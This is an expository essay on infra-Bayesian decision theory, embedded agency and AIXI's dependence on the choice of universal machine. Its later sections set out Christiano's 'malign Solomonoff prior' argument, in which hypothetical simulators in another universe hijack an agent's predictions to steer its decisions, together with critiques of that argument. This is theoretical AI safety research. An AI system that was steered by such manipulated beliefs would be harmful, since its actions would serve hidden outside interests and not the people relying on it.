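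A Bayesian who averages the distributions in the set does not get the same result, because the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the even-numbered bits. For instance, a Bayesian who treats those bits as tosses of a fair coin is certain that half of them will be 1s in the long run, even though they might come from an opponent or from a process that no program can compute.

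A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, which means that it contains every mixture of its members and the limit of any sequence of them. For a single event, it is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace the name to Isaac Levi, the philosopher who argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. An agent with a credal set κ chooses the act whose expected reward is highest in the worst case:

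$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{\nu \in \kappa} \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu}[r(a,b)]$$

Here b is the outcome and r(a, b) is the reward for act a when b happens. Adding mixtures and limits of distributions already in the set never makes the worst case worse, so requiring the set to be closed and convex doesn't affect any choice.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with a paradox from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if you draw the colour you named. People value either bet on the first urn more than either bet on the second. No pair of priors, one for each urn, can explain this, because the two bets on an urn must be worth $100 in total. With a credal set, you can give red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 in the second urn. Under the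 rule, each bet on that urn is then worth $40, and each bet on the first is worth $50.

Under this rule, an agent can gain by randomizing. Suppose you get a free bet on the second urn and only have to name a colour, red or black. Whichever you name, your expected winnings may be as low as $40. If you toss a fair coin to decide, they are $50 whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian never gains anything in expectation by tossing a coin like this.

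An infra-Bayesian agent usually considers many credal sets and has a prior over them. It values an act by finding its worst-case value in each set and averaging these values using the prior's weights. If an act has a worst-case value of 5 in a set with weight 0.7 and 1 in a set with weight 0.3, its value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. This weakens realizability, since one of the agent's hypotheses must still be true but need not be complete. A designer could guarantee a true hypothesis by including the set of all distributions, but that hypothesis gives the agent no information about what its acts will achieve.

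### The bet against Omega

Gelb uses a bet to show how a Bayesian's certainty can cost money. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of true answers are equally likely. A predictor called Omega knows the true answers, can predict how its opponent will reply, and chooses which question to ask. The opponent can answer yes, answer no, or decline to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

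Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of how he will answer. Whichever question he hears, he can give the answer he thinks is more likely. That answer has at least an even chance of being correct, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, and he bets.

Suppose Bob will say yes to either question. A quarter of the time, both true answers are yes and Omega cannot stop him from winning. Otherwise, Omega asks a question whose answer is no. Bob's average result is

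$$0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$$

and it is the same for any other pair of answers he might plan to give.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the story, has a credal set containing every joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's question in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely. In one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, so a plan to say yes is worth −$0.475 in the worst case. Every other plan for answering does equally badly under some distribution in the set. Declining is worth $0 under all of them, so Ingrid declines.

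This isn't a Dutch book in the strict sense, though Gelb calls it one, because a Dutch book guarantees a loss and Bob wins a quarter of the time. Over many rounds he will almost certainly lose money, but even that isn't guaranteed. Omega also profits by knowing the answers to the questions, whereas in a strict Dutch book against credences that violate the probability axioms, the bookmaker needs to know only the credences. Bob's credences may obey the axioms, and his mistake is to be certain of something false.

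Gelb accepts that Bob could avoid the loss by giving up an assumption about causes, but says this would commit him to an odd causal structure. In fact, Bob can believe both that Omega has predicted his answer and that his answer affects neither the truth nor Omega's question. Saying yes is then evidence that Omega has asked a question whose answer is no. If Bob follows evidential decision theory, he calculates that either answer is worth −$0.475, and he declines.

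Causal decision theory doesn't protect him, even if he knows exactly how Omega works. Once he hears the question, he assigns some probability to the true answer being yes, and he assumes that what he says doesn't affect this probability. Either yes or no must then have at least an even chance of being correct, so some bet always seems to be worth at least 5 cents.

Bob doesn't need a detailed model of Omega either. Suppose his credence is 0.01 that he will be wrong three times in four whatever he says, and 0.99 that he will be wrong half the time. If he loses 15 of the first 20 rounds, his credence in the first hypothesis rises to about 0.12. The next bet is then worth about −1.4 cents by the evidential calculation, so he stops betting.

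Ingrid has reason to decline the bet only if she has no coin to toss or Omega can predict how it will land. If she answers by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, she will be right half the time whichever question Omega asks. The bet is then worth 5 cents under every distribution in her set, so under the worst-case rule she should take it.

The bet therefore doesn't show that Bayesian agents must lose to Omega. Bob needs to have considered beforehand a hypothesis in which Omega exploits him, while Ingrid is safe as long as she has left open how Omega picks its questions.

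### Updating and prediction

An obvious way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it on the evidence, but an agent that does this may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy's example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1 million only if it predicts you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950. After heads, an agent that conditions in the ordinary way sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay.

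Kosoy and Appel keep the agent to its plan by adding two numbers to each probability distribution μ in the set. The value of a reward function f becomes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

λ is the initial probability of the actual course of events, and b is the expected reward from courses of events that did not happen. After heads, λ is 0.5. For an agent that pays, b is $500,000, half of what it would have received after tails, and the total is again $499,950. For an agent that refuses, both terms of the total are zero.

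A Bayesian can work out what to believe without considering what she wants. Kosoy points out that infra-Bayesian updating, by contrast, depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if the evidence had been different.

The worst-case rule can also handle worlds that contain predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers the agent a closed box and an open box with $1,000 in it. The closed box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can let Omega predict anything, but specify that the agent receives infinite utility if a prediction is false. The hypothesis fits all the agent's observations as long as Omega never makes a mistake. A false prediction is never the worst case, so the agent chooses as if the prediction will be correct and takes only the closed box.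 Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event.

This method fails when a prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second one only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the second box full. If Omega wrongly predicts that you would take both, it leaves the second box empty, and nothing you do can prove the prediction wrong. The false prediction is therefore a possible worst case. Kosoy can avoid the problem by having the agent sometimes act at random, or by giving such situations infinitely small probabilities. On AXRP she called both solutions "a little hacky".

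### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

Kosoy's 2024 work, her master's thesis, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among acts without knowing which credal set belongs to each one. In every round, the agent picks an act x, an adversary picks any distribution from the credal set h*(x), and the agent sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution. The *regret* after T rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

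V* is the best expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true credal sets. Kosoy proved that when the hypotheses have a suitable linear structure, an algorithm can keep the regret roughly proportional to the square root of T, the number of rounds. If the regret were 200 after 10,000 rounds, it would be about 400 after 40,000, so the average shortfall per round would halve.

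One of her examples is a city that has to set its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The total number of leisure trips is constant on average, but their division between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. The algorithm learns the average totals and, without a theory of why people prefer the beach, finds settings that keep waiting times low for the worst division of trips.

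According to Kosoy, this generality comes with a weaker standard of regret. Her theory compares the agent's reward with what it could have guaranteed, rather than with the reward from the best fixed act in hindsight, as other theories of learning against an adversary do. If the true hypothesis is that an act yields a reward of at least 0.7, but in practice it always yields 0.8, an agent that averages 0.7 has no regret by this standard.

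In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the theory to agents that take a series of actions in each round. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret below a fixed multiple of T to some power less than 1. Whether a problem is learnable depends largely on how much reward the agent might lose by confusing hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. If this loss shrinks fast enough as the hypotheses become more alike, and the agent can estimate the outcomes well enough, the problem is learnable. If the loss shrinks too slowly, the problem is not learnable.

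The estimation method is a prediction market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Another bettor profits if the market predicts more reward than the agent receives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. That total limits how much any bettor can win, so the market's errors must stay small.

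For one standard class of problems with several steps in each round, Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to about √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring other factors, this reduces regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 1,000. But their algorithms take too long to run on large problems.

### Tests against Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

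In the first comparison, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses new probabilities at every step, so past payouts don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per step. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses an average of 0.3 per step compared with picking the first arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can lose an average of 0.5 per step, if the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

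This test isn't evidence that infra-Bayesianism is better than Bayesian reasoning in general. The Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led them to choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution also has a drawback, because the agent would keep choosing the second arm however often the first one gave a higher reward.

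In this version of Newcomb's problem, the open box contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 if Omega predicts that the agent will take only the closed box. If the predictions are correct with probability α, taking only the closed box pays 10α on average and taking both pays 10(1 − α) + 1. These are equal at α = 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box above this value and both boxes below it. The programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An evidential agent would also take only the closed box if the predictor were accurate enough.

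The most informative test has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world nothing else happens. In a "risky" world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but judges each act by how well it does in whichever kind of world is worse for that act. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the risky kind of world and, in the results below, always choose the act with the highest expected reward.

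| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster without a prior for the risky kind of world, while a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior does not. Thompson sampling helps the misinformed Bayesian agent very little. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to an agent's regret, so 99 pulls add up to 39.6.

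The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior was also easy to beat. A regret of 9.6 for one pull of the trapped arm implies that each pull has a 1 per cent chance of the large loss, which makes the average loss 10. Without that loss, the arm's advantage over the other is only 0.4, so a Bayesian agent would avoid it if its credence in the risky kind of world were above 0.04. The test compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents whose priors were 0.99 and 0.01, but a moderately cautious Bayesian would have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian one.

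All these problems are tiny: each has only a few possible outcomes, and one act has no lasting effect on the next. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the agent lacks the guarantee that Kosoy proved for her algorithm.

### Whether the best act is computable in practice

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the fact that an agent has limited computing power, so it matters whether such an agent could follow the theory. Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which it could. Each act is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another, and both balls may have many dimensions. The reward is a linear function of the act and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the act to the average outcome. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds, and its regret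 grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

The algorithm uses an ellipsoid to record which average outcomes it has found to be possible for different acts. It scores each act by its worst outcome, with a penalty for outcomes far from those it has observed, and repeats the act with the best score. When the average outcome moves far enough from the record, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It does not need to learn how the adversary might have behaved in directions it never uses.

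Small changes to the problem make it *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. This happens if the ball of outcomes is replaced by a simplex (the set of probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes), if the acts form a general polytope (a shape with flat sides), or if the equations are slightly more complex. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best act. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best act is easy once the agent knows the true hypothesis, but learning that hypothesis is hard.

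These results show that leaving parts of the world open doesn't by itself make an agent's calculations tractable. An agent that omits the details of other people's behaviour from its hypotheses doesn't have to model those details, but it may still have to search through everything those people could do. The results don't favour Bayesian agents, though, since Bayesian calculations can be intractable too.

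### Is the pessimism unfounded?

Kosoy called infra-Bayesianism "sort of pessimistic" in the interview. A critic could say that it replaces an unjustified certainty that the world is simple with an equally unjustified expectation that the world is hostile.

This misdescribes what the agent believes. Ingrid assigns no probability to Omega choosing the worst question for her, so she doesn't believe that it probably will. Kosoy writes in her thesis that the "opponent" in the mathematics merely represents the agent's aversion to risk when it cannot quantify its uncertainty. Kosoy and Pathak add that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, much as maximizing expected utility follows from the axioms of the older representation theorems.

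The charge has more force as a criticism of how the agent acts. By a standard theorem about zero-sum games, an agent that can randomize and chooses the best worst case also chooses an act that is best under one particular distribution in its set. In a single decision, it therefore acts like a Bayesian who is certain of the least favourable distribution. The two differ in how they value other bets. An infra-Bayesian, unlike any Bayesian, might value a $100 bet on each colour in Ellsberg's second urn at $40. But this difference does not help an agent that pulls the worse arm 99 times in a safe world.

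The agent's pessimism depends on its credal sets. If each set contains one distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If its only hypothesis is the set of all distributions, the worst case is usually equally bad for every act, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Someone has to choose sets between these extremes, and the worst-case rule doesn't determine that choice any more than the probability axioms determine a prior. In the slot-machine test, for example, the theory didn't require the second arm's interval to start at 0.4.

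Learning can reduce the pessimism. Several hypotheses may be true at once, because a true hypothesis need not be complete. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose Omega actually picks its questions by tossing a coin. If Ingrid's hypotheses include this and her algorithm has low regret, she will eventually earn about 5 cents a round. She may keep declining forever if her hypotheses don't include it.

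The algorithms that achieve low regret are also less pessimistic than the worst-case rule suggests. Kosoy's algorithm acts on the hypothesis with the best worst case, out of those that its observations have not ruled out. If that hypothesis is true, the agent does well, and if it is false, the agent tends to find out. The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about what will happen under each hypothesis, but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It no longer weighs the hypotheses by a prior, just as an agent using Thompson sampling no longer maximizes expected utility.

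This optimism is safe only if mistakes are reversible. Kosoy notes that performance guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the agent cannot do itself permanent harm. If the world contains traps that can cause such harm, an agent that tries a promising hypothesis may not survive to learn that it was false, but an agent that applies the worst-case rule to every possible trap may never try anything. A Bayesian faces the same choice, and her prior determines which risks she takes.

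Caution is easiest to defend when something in the world is trying to exploit the agent, or when a rare loss would be very large compared with the usual gains. It is harder to defend when the uncertainty is about something that has no aims, such as the weather. An infra-Bayesian can use ordinary probabilities for the weather and a credal set for Omega, but the theory does not specify which parts of the world to treat in which way.

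Credal sets also keep AIXI's boundary between agent and world. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses take the agent's act as an input and return a set of distributions over what it might observe. They allow for the agent's inability to describe the whole world, but they don't identify which part of the world is the agent.

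## Finding oneself in the world described

Suppose a physicist knew every law of nature and the exact starting state of the universe. With enough computing power, she could work out where every particle will be at noon tomorrow. She still would not know what she will see at noon, because her calculation describes billions of people without identifying which one she is.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses must predict the agent's own observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Kosoy pointed out that such an agent therefore cannot use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. It also needs rules for translating quantum fields into the pixels of one particular camera, and these rules are extremely complex even if the laws are short and elegant.

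A *bridge hypothesis*, Bensinger's remedy for the anvil problem, supplies this translation. A small part of one might be "The signal in this wire is the leftmost pixel of what I see." In *Embedded World-Models*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant discuss *naturalized induction*, the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. They imagine an agent that separates what it knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. They are not sure that this structure is right. Babies don't seem to learn this way, and every hypothesis would describe the world from no point of view, which may be strange for an agent that lives in it.

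Kosoy illustrates the problem with a towel thrown over the agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds except when all its pixels are black, in which case a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because a law about one camera would first have to specify that camera among everything in the universe. But AIXI's programs already output the pixels, so they need only a few extra bits to express "all pixels black". If the exception adds 20 bits, it gets about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. That is far more than a physicist would allow, and nothing the camera shows while covered can count against the exception.

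Kosoy also told Filan that a Cartesian agent cannot reason about evolution, or about anything else that happened before it existed, because it defines everything in terms of its own experience. This seems too strong, because a program that simulates the universe from its beginning will include the agent's origins. But AIXI's only reason to expect that it has origins is that such a program may be short.

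### What an address costs

The simplest kind of bridge is an address. A program simulates a universe, follows instructions for finding one observer in it, and outputs what that observer sees. Under the Solomonoff prior, its weight is

$$w = 2^{-(\ell_{\text{universe}} + \ell_{\text{address}})}$$

where the two lengths are in bits. Suppose Ann and Ben live in the same universe and have had exactly the same experiences so far. The laws and starting conditions take 1,000 bits, Ann's address takes 300 and Ben's takes 350. Ann's program then has a weight of 2^−1,300 and Ben's has 2^−1,350. The 50-bit difference makes Ann's weight 2^50 times as large, or about a million billion times. An agent that has had these experiences, and considers only these two programs, should be almost certain that it is Ann.

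Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a general rule of this kind for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Its name, UDASSA, combines the "universal distribution" (another name for the Solomonoff prior) with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Under the rule, you reason as if your present moment of experience were drawn at random from all possible moments of experience, with each moment's chance proportional to its weight under the universal distribution.

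This commits the agent to the unusual view that copies in the same place divide that place's weight among them. Suppose Ann is alone in one room, while a second room, whose address is equally short, contains 1,024 people with exactly her experiences. Someone who counted all 1,025 people equally would have a credence of 1/1,025 in being the person alone. Under UDASSA, specifying one of the people in the second room takes about ten more bits than specifying Ann, because the program must also pick out one person from 1,024. Each of them therefore has 1/1,024 of Ann's weight. Together they have the same weight as she does, so the credence in being alone is 1/2.

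The weight need not be divided evenly among the copies. If they stand in a long row, copy number 1,000,000 gets more weight than number 739,208 because its position has a shorter description. The agent should then expect to be at a round number. It is hard to see why a person's chance of being somewhere should depend on how briefly someone could describe the place.

Kosoy thinks that copying causes trouble for Bayesians even when they know exactly how the physical world works. In one of her examples, retold here with coins, every robot in a population repeatedly tosses a fair coin. After each toss, it presses one of two buttons. The red button copies the robot if its coin landed heads, and the blue button copies it if the coin landed tails. If all the robots press red, every two robots become three on average, two of which remember heads, so a robot picked at random remembers heads about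 two thirds of the time. If they all press blue, it remembers heads only about a third of the time. The apparent chance of heads thus depends on what the robots do after the toss. An ordinary hypothesis about an environment cannot represent this, because under such a hypothesis later acts cannot affect the probability of earlier observations.

The frequencies can also shift when the robots have no choices to make. Suppose one robot starts in a red room. At each step, a robot in a red room moves to a blue one, and the environment replaces a robot in a blue room with two robots, one in a red room and one in a blue room. After two steps, half of the robots remember going from blue to red on the second step. After three steps, only a third do. In this example the share settles at about 38 per cent, so a single hypothesis can eventually be accurate. Kosoy argues that no such hypothesis exists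 in general once the robots' choices determine who is copied.

Kosoy's solution uses the infra-Bayesian treatment of predictors. An imaginary opponent picks a moment, guesses the robots' policy up to then, and draws one robot's history from the resulting population. A wrong guess is never the worst case, just as a false prediction was never the worst case in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy expects the average robot to do well whichever fixed method we use to weight the copies, so the agent would not have to choose one. She assumed, but did not prove, that robots can learn this hypothesis.

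A Bayesian could instead keep the chance of heads at 1/2 and choose a rule for weighting the copies. UDASSA may support this. If the shortest program that locates a robot follows its history and uses one bit at each copying to pick a copy, then the two copies together have the same weight as the original, and heads keeps its weight of 1/2. But a shorter program might locate the same robot by its position, and UDASSA would then give a different answer.

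### Simulators who choose what comes next

If an agent's credences depend on the length of the description that locates it in the world, it may give a long, roundabout hypothesis more credence than the obvious one. Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior is "malign" for this reason. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) sets out the argument at length.

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
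2. Some of the inhabitants discover their universe's laws and realize that it is one of the programs in the Solomonoff prior. They work out which simple rules for reading output from their universe would pick up signals they can control.
3. Some of them want to affect other universes. They look for agents who use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and they simulate what those agents have observed.
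4. They send out those observations as their signals, so a program that reads the signals predicts the agent's past perfectly. At least one such program is short enough to rival the honest program, which simulates the agent's own universe and points to the agent.
5. From some important moment on, the simulators send whatever suits them. The agent's predictions about the consequences of its acts then depend partly on their choices.

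Xu explains the detour with an imaginary programming language in which you must type every letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks. One command runs quoted text as a program in an ordinary language. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to write it in the ordinary language, quote it, and use that command. Similarly, the shortest description of an agent's observations might first describe somebody else's universe.

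For the first step, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The shortest program he found for the rule contains about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a way of reading the output, rounds the total up to 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent life. The 8 bytes are a guess. They can specify any pattern on an 8-by-8 grid, but Xu gives no evidence that any of these patterns would produce intelligent life.

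Wei Dai's comparison shows how the fourth step could work. Wyeth (2025) in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes it. Let Predictoria be the agent's universe and Adversaria the simulators', and suppose that both have the laws P but different starting conditions, I_P and I_A. The lengths of the two programs are roughly

$$K(P) + K(I_P \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

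$$K(P) + K(I_A \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

K is the length of the shortest description, and the vertical bar means "given". The terms for the laws cancel, and the simulators and their machines need no extra bits because they develop from the starting conditions. If the two sets of starting conditions are equally simple, the comparison depends only on the pointers.

Suppose that an 80-bit pointer picks out one of 2^80 places in each universe, and that one of these places in Predictoria is the agent's planet. If the inhabitants of Adversaria have built a trillion simulations of that planet in different places, the simulations together have about 2^40 times the weight of the original. The 1,024 people in one room gained no weight because they shared the room's address, but the simulations do because they fill places that would otherwise have held something else. Dai notes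 that it must also be fairly common for civilizations to reach this stage and want to run such simulations.

The simulators may have a second advantage. The honest program has to specify a robot's sensors rather than the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and this information makes the program longer, which lowers its weight in the Solomonoff prior. Simulators care only about decision-makers, so they never consider stars or dust. Xu guesses that they could limit themselves to agents whose version of the prior favours the simulators' own universe, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion, and to important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. This would give them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

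### Where the argument could fail

Each step of the argument has critics. Wyeth lists the conditions Adversaria would have to meet. Life must evolve there without the program describing it, since a program containing a description of intelligence could use that description to find the real agent directly. Life must also evolve early enough that specifying the time of the simulation doesn't take too many bits. The inhabitants need a lot of computing power, and they must care very much about universes they can never touch, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.

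The simulators may be unable to control the simplest signals. In the Game of Life, the easiest cell to read is one near the start of time, before anybody exists to control it. Christiano answers that the honest program has the same problem, because it must also start reading at a particular late moment. The simulators' program need only be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

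Another objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. This would be true if the program contained an instruction to switch. But the simulators decide to switch for their own reasons, which follow from the laws and starting conditions already in the program.

Rival simulators may also want opposite things, and their influence might then cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with length that the simplest civilization interested in a given decision may outweigh all the others. If a hundred civilizations had equal weight, each could try to influence the decision with a probability of 1 per cent, giving them equal expected shares without competing. But they would have to cooperate without ever being able to contact each other, and Wyeth notes that it may be hard to reason about one computable universe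 from within another.

In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist says he thinks the argument has a deeper flaw. The simulators would be able to influence the Solomonoff prior, but they live in a computable universe and no program can compute that prior, so they cannot understand it or simulate anybody who really uses it. They could understand a computable substitute and simulate people who use it, but those people would want answers in a reasonable time and would choose a method that favours fast programs. A program that simulates a universe, waits for life to evolve and then has that life simulate another universe is extremely slow, so it would get little weight in the substitute, which the simulators therefore could not influence.

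He adds that, to find out what the substitute predicts, the simulators must simulate it running all its programs, including the one for their own universe. A simulation of a universe from inside it always runs slower than the universe itself, so by the time the simulators discovered which of their signals mattered, they would already have sent it.

A commenter replies that the simulators need only a rough understanding. If you are one of ten experts advising a government, you can guess how it decides whom to trust and adjust your advice, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist doubts that a rough understanding is enough. In physics, a tiny effect sometimes changes a whole system, as friction in the thin layer of air next to a wing does. He suspects that small errors matter in the same way when a prior contains simulators who reason about that prior.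 Neither has a proof, but the reply does show that the simulators don't need to compute the prior exactly. It doesn't show whether they could predict a particular decision well enough to exploit it.

Experience may reduce the simulators' influence too. Each time an important moment passes and physics continues as usual, the agent can rule out the programs that would have changed something then. Dai answers that the simulators could keep starting new simulations from the latest undisturbed history, so their total weight need not fall. Wyeth replies that a program must still specify when the interference happens, and moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. An agent should therefore eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, but this may take a long time, and the important decisions may come first.

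A reader commenting on Wyeth's post suggested that a sensible agent could refuse to give in to threats and bribes, because simulators who knew these had no effect on it would have no reason to simulate it. Another reader objected that the agent would not recognize the simulators' influence as a threat. Its model of the world would start to predict that most of its available acts lead to disaster. To discount that prediction, the agent would need a reason to distrust its own beliefs, and that reason would have to come from the same prior.

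### Simple on which machine?

All these comparisons depend on the choice of universal machine, because a universe or an address has a definite length only relative to one. Dai asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether this means that complexity is subjective. For prediction, the usual answer is that the choice of machine changes the error bounds only by a constant.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no similar protection when it has to act. Suppose that AIXI cares only about its first m steps and has two possible acts, 0 and 1. Starting from any universal machine U, they define another by

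$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) := U(p,\; a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t})$$

Every program for the new machine begins with an m-bit mask s. Wherever s has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's act for the other one. It then runs the rest of the program, p, on the old machine.

When m = 1, half of the weight belongs to programs with the mask 0 and half to otherwise identical programs with the mask 1. If the agent chooses act 0, one group of programs treats it as 0 and the other as 1. If it chooses act 1, the groups switch, so the total is the same. With a longer mask, every sequence of acts likewise becomes an even mixture of all possible sequences. The agent's acts then have no effect on its expected rewards, so every policy counts as optimal.

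Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and a designer would have to build a new machine for each lifetime m. A second construction needs no fixed lifetime. For any policy that a program can compute, some universal prior makes AIXI as dogmatic about following it as the reflective agents were about their habits in matching pennies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and AIXI is 99.9 per cent sure that departing from the policy brings disaster, departing is worth at most 0.001 to it, so it follows the policy if doing so is worth more than that.

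The choice of machine also affects what it means for AIXI to be optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. A suitable choice of machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any given computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, if two policies act differently after some history, there is an environment that can produce that history and then rewards only the first policy's action. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory".

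Elsewhere, Wyeth defends AIXI by saying that the choice of machine expresses prior knowledge, and that an agent is right not to try an experiment it has prior reason to think is risky. An engineer could also correct the agent's mistakes by showing it a history in which the experiment goes well. This is a fair defence of a prior that someone has chosen for good reasons, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a short program is a neutral guide to what is likely.

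The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view by asking why anyone should prefer shorter programs at all. An agent with infinitely many programs to consider cannot give them all the same positive probability. Only finitely many can have a probability above any given level (at most a hundred can have 1 per cent or more), so very long programs must get very small probabilities. But this is true however the agent assigns its probabilities, even if it prefers longer programs up to a length of a billion bits and favours shorter ones only after that. The argument therefore does not support the specific rule that each extra bit halves the weight, or the choice of any particular machine. Carlsmith finds the Solomonoff prior appealing, but he thinks the case for it is far from conclusive.

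The problem is worse for an agent's beliefs about where it is than for ordinary prediction. When two programs predict different observations, evidence can eventually overcome a bad choice of machine. But Ann and Ben have had the same experiences, so evidence cannot change the ratio of 2^50 between their weights until their experiences diverge. A machine with a built-in instruction for finding Ben might make his address 100 bits shorter, and the agent would then be almost certain that it was Ben.

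The usual defence of the Solomonoff prior may fail for a real agent, even for prediction. Critics object that the prior depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply to the first objection that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and to the second that programs can approximate it. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge.

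### Discovery or defect

Wyeth used to think that the malign prior argument, if sound, would reveal something about our situation. On this view, if good reasoning shows that we are probably in a simulation and that the simulators may interfere, we ought to take this into account, and a prior that does so is not malign. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives this view some support by arguing that Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one.

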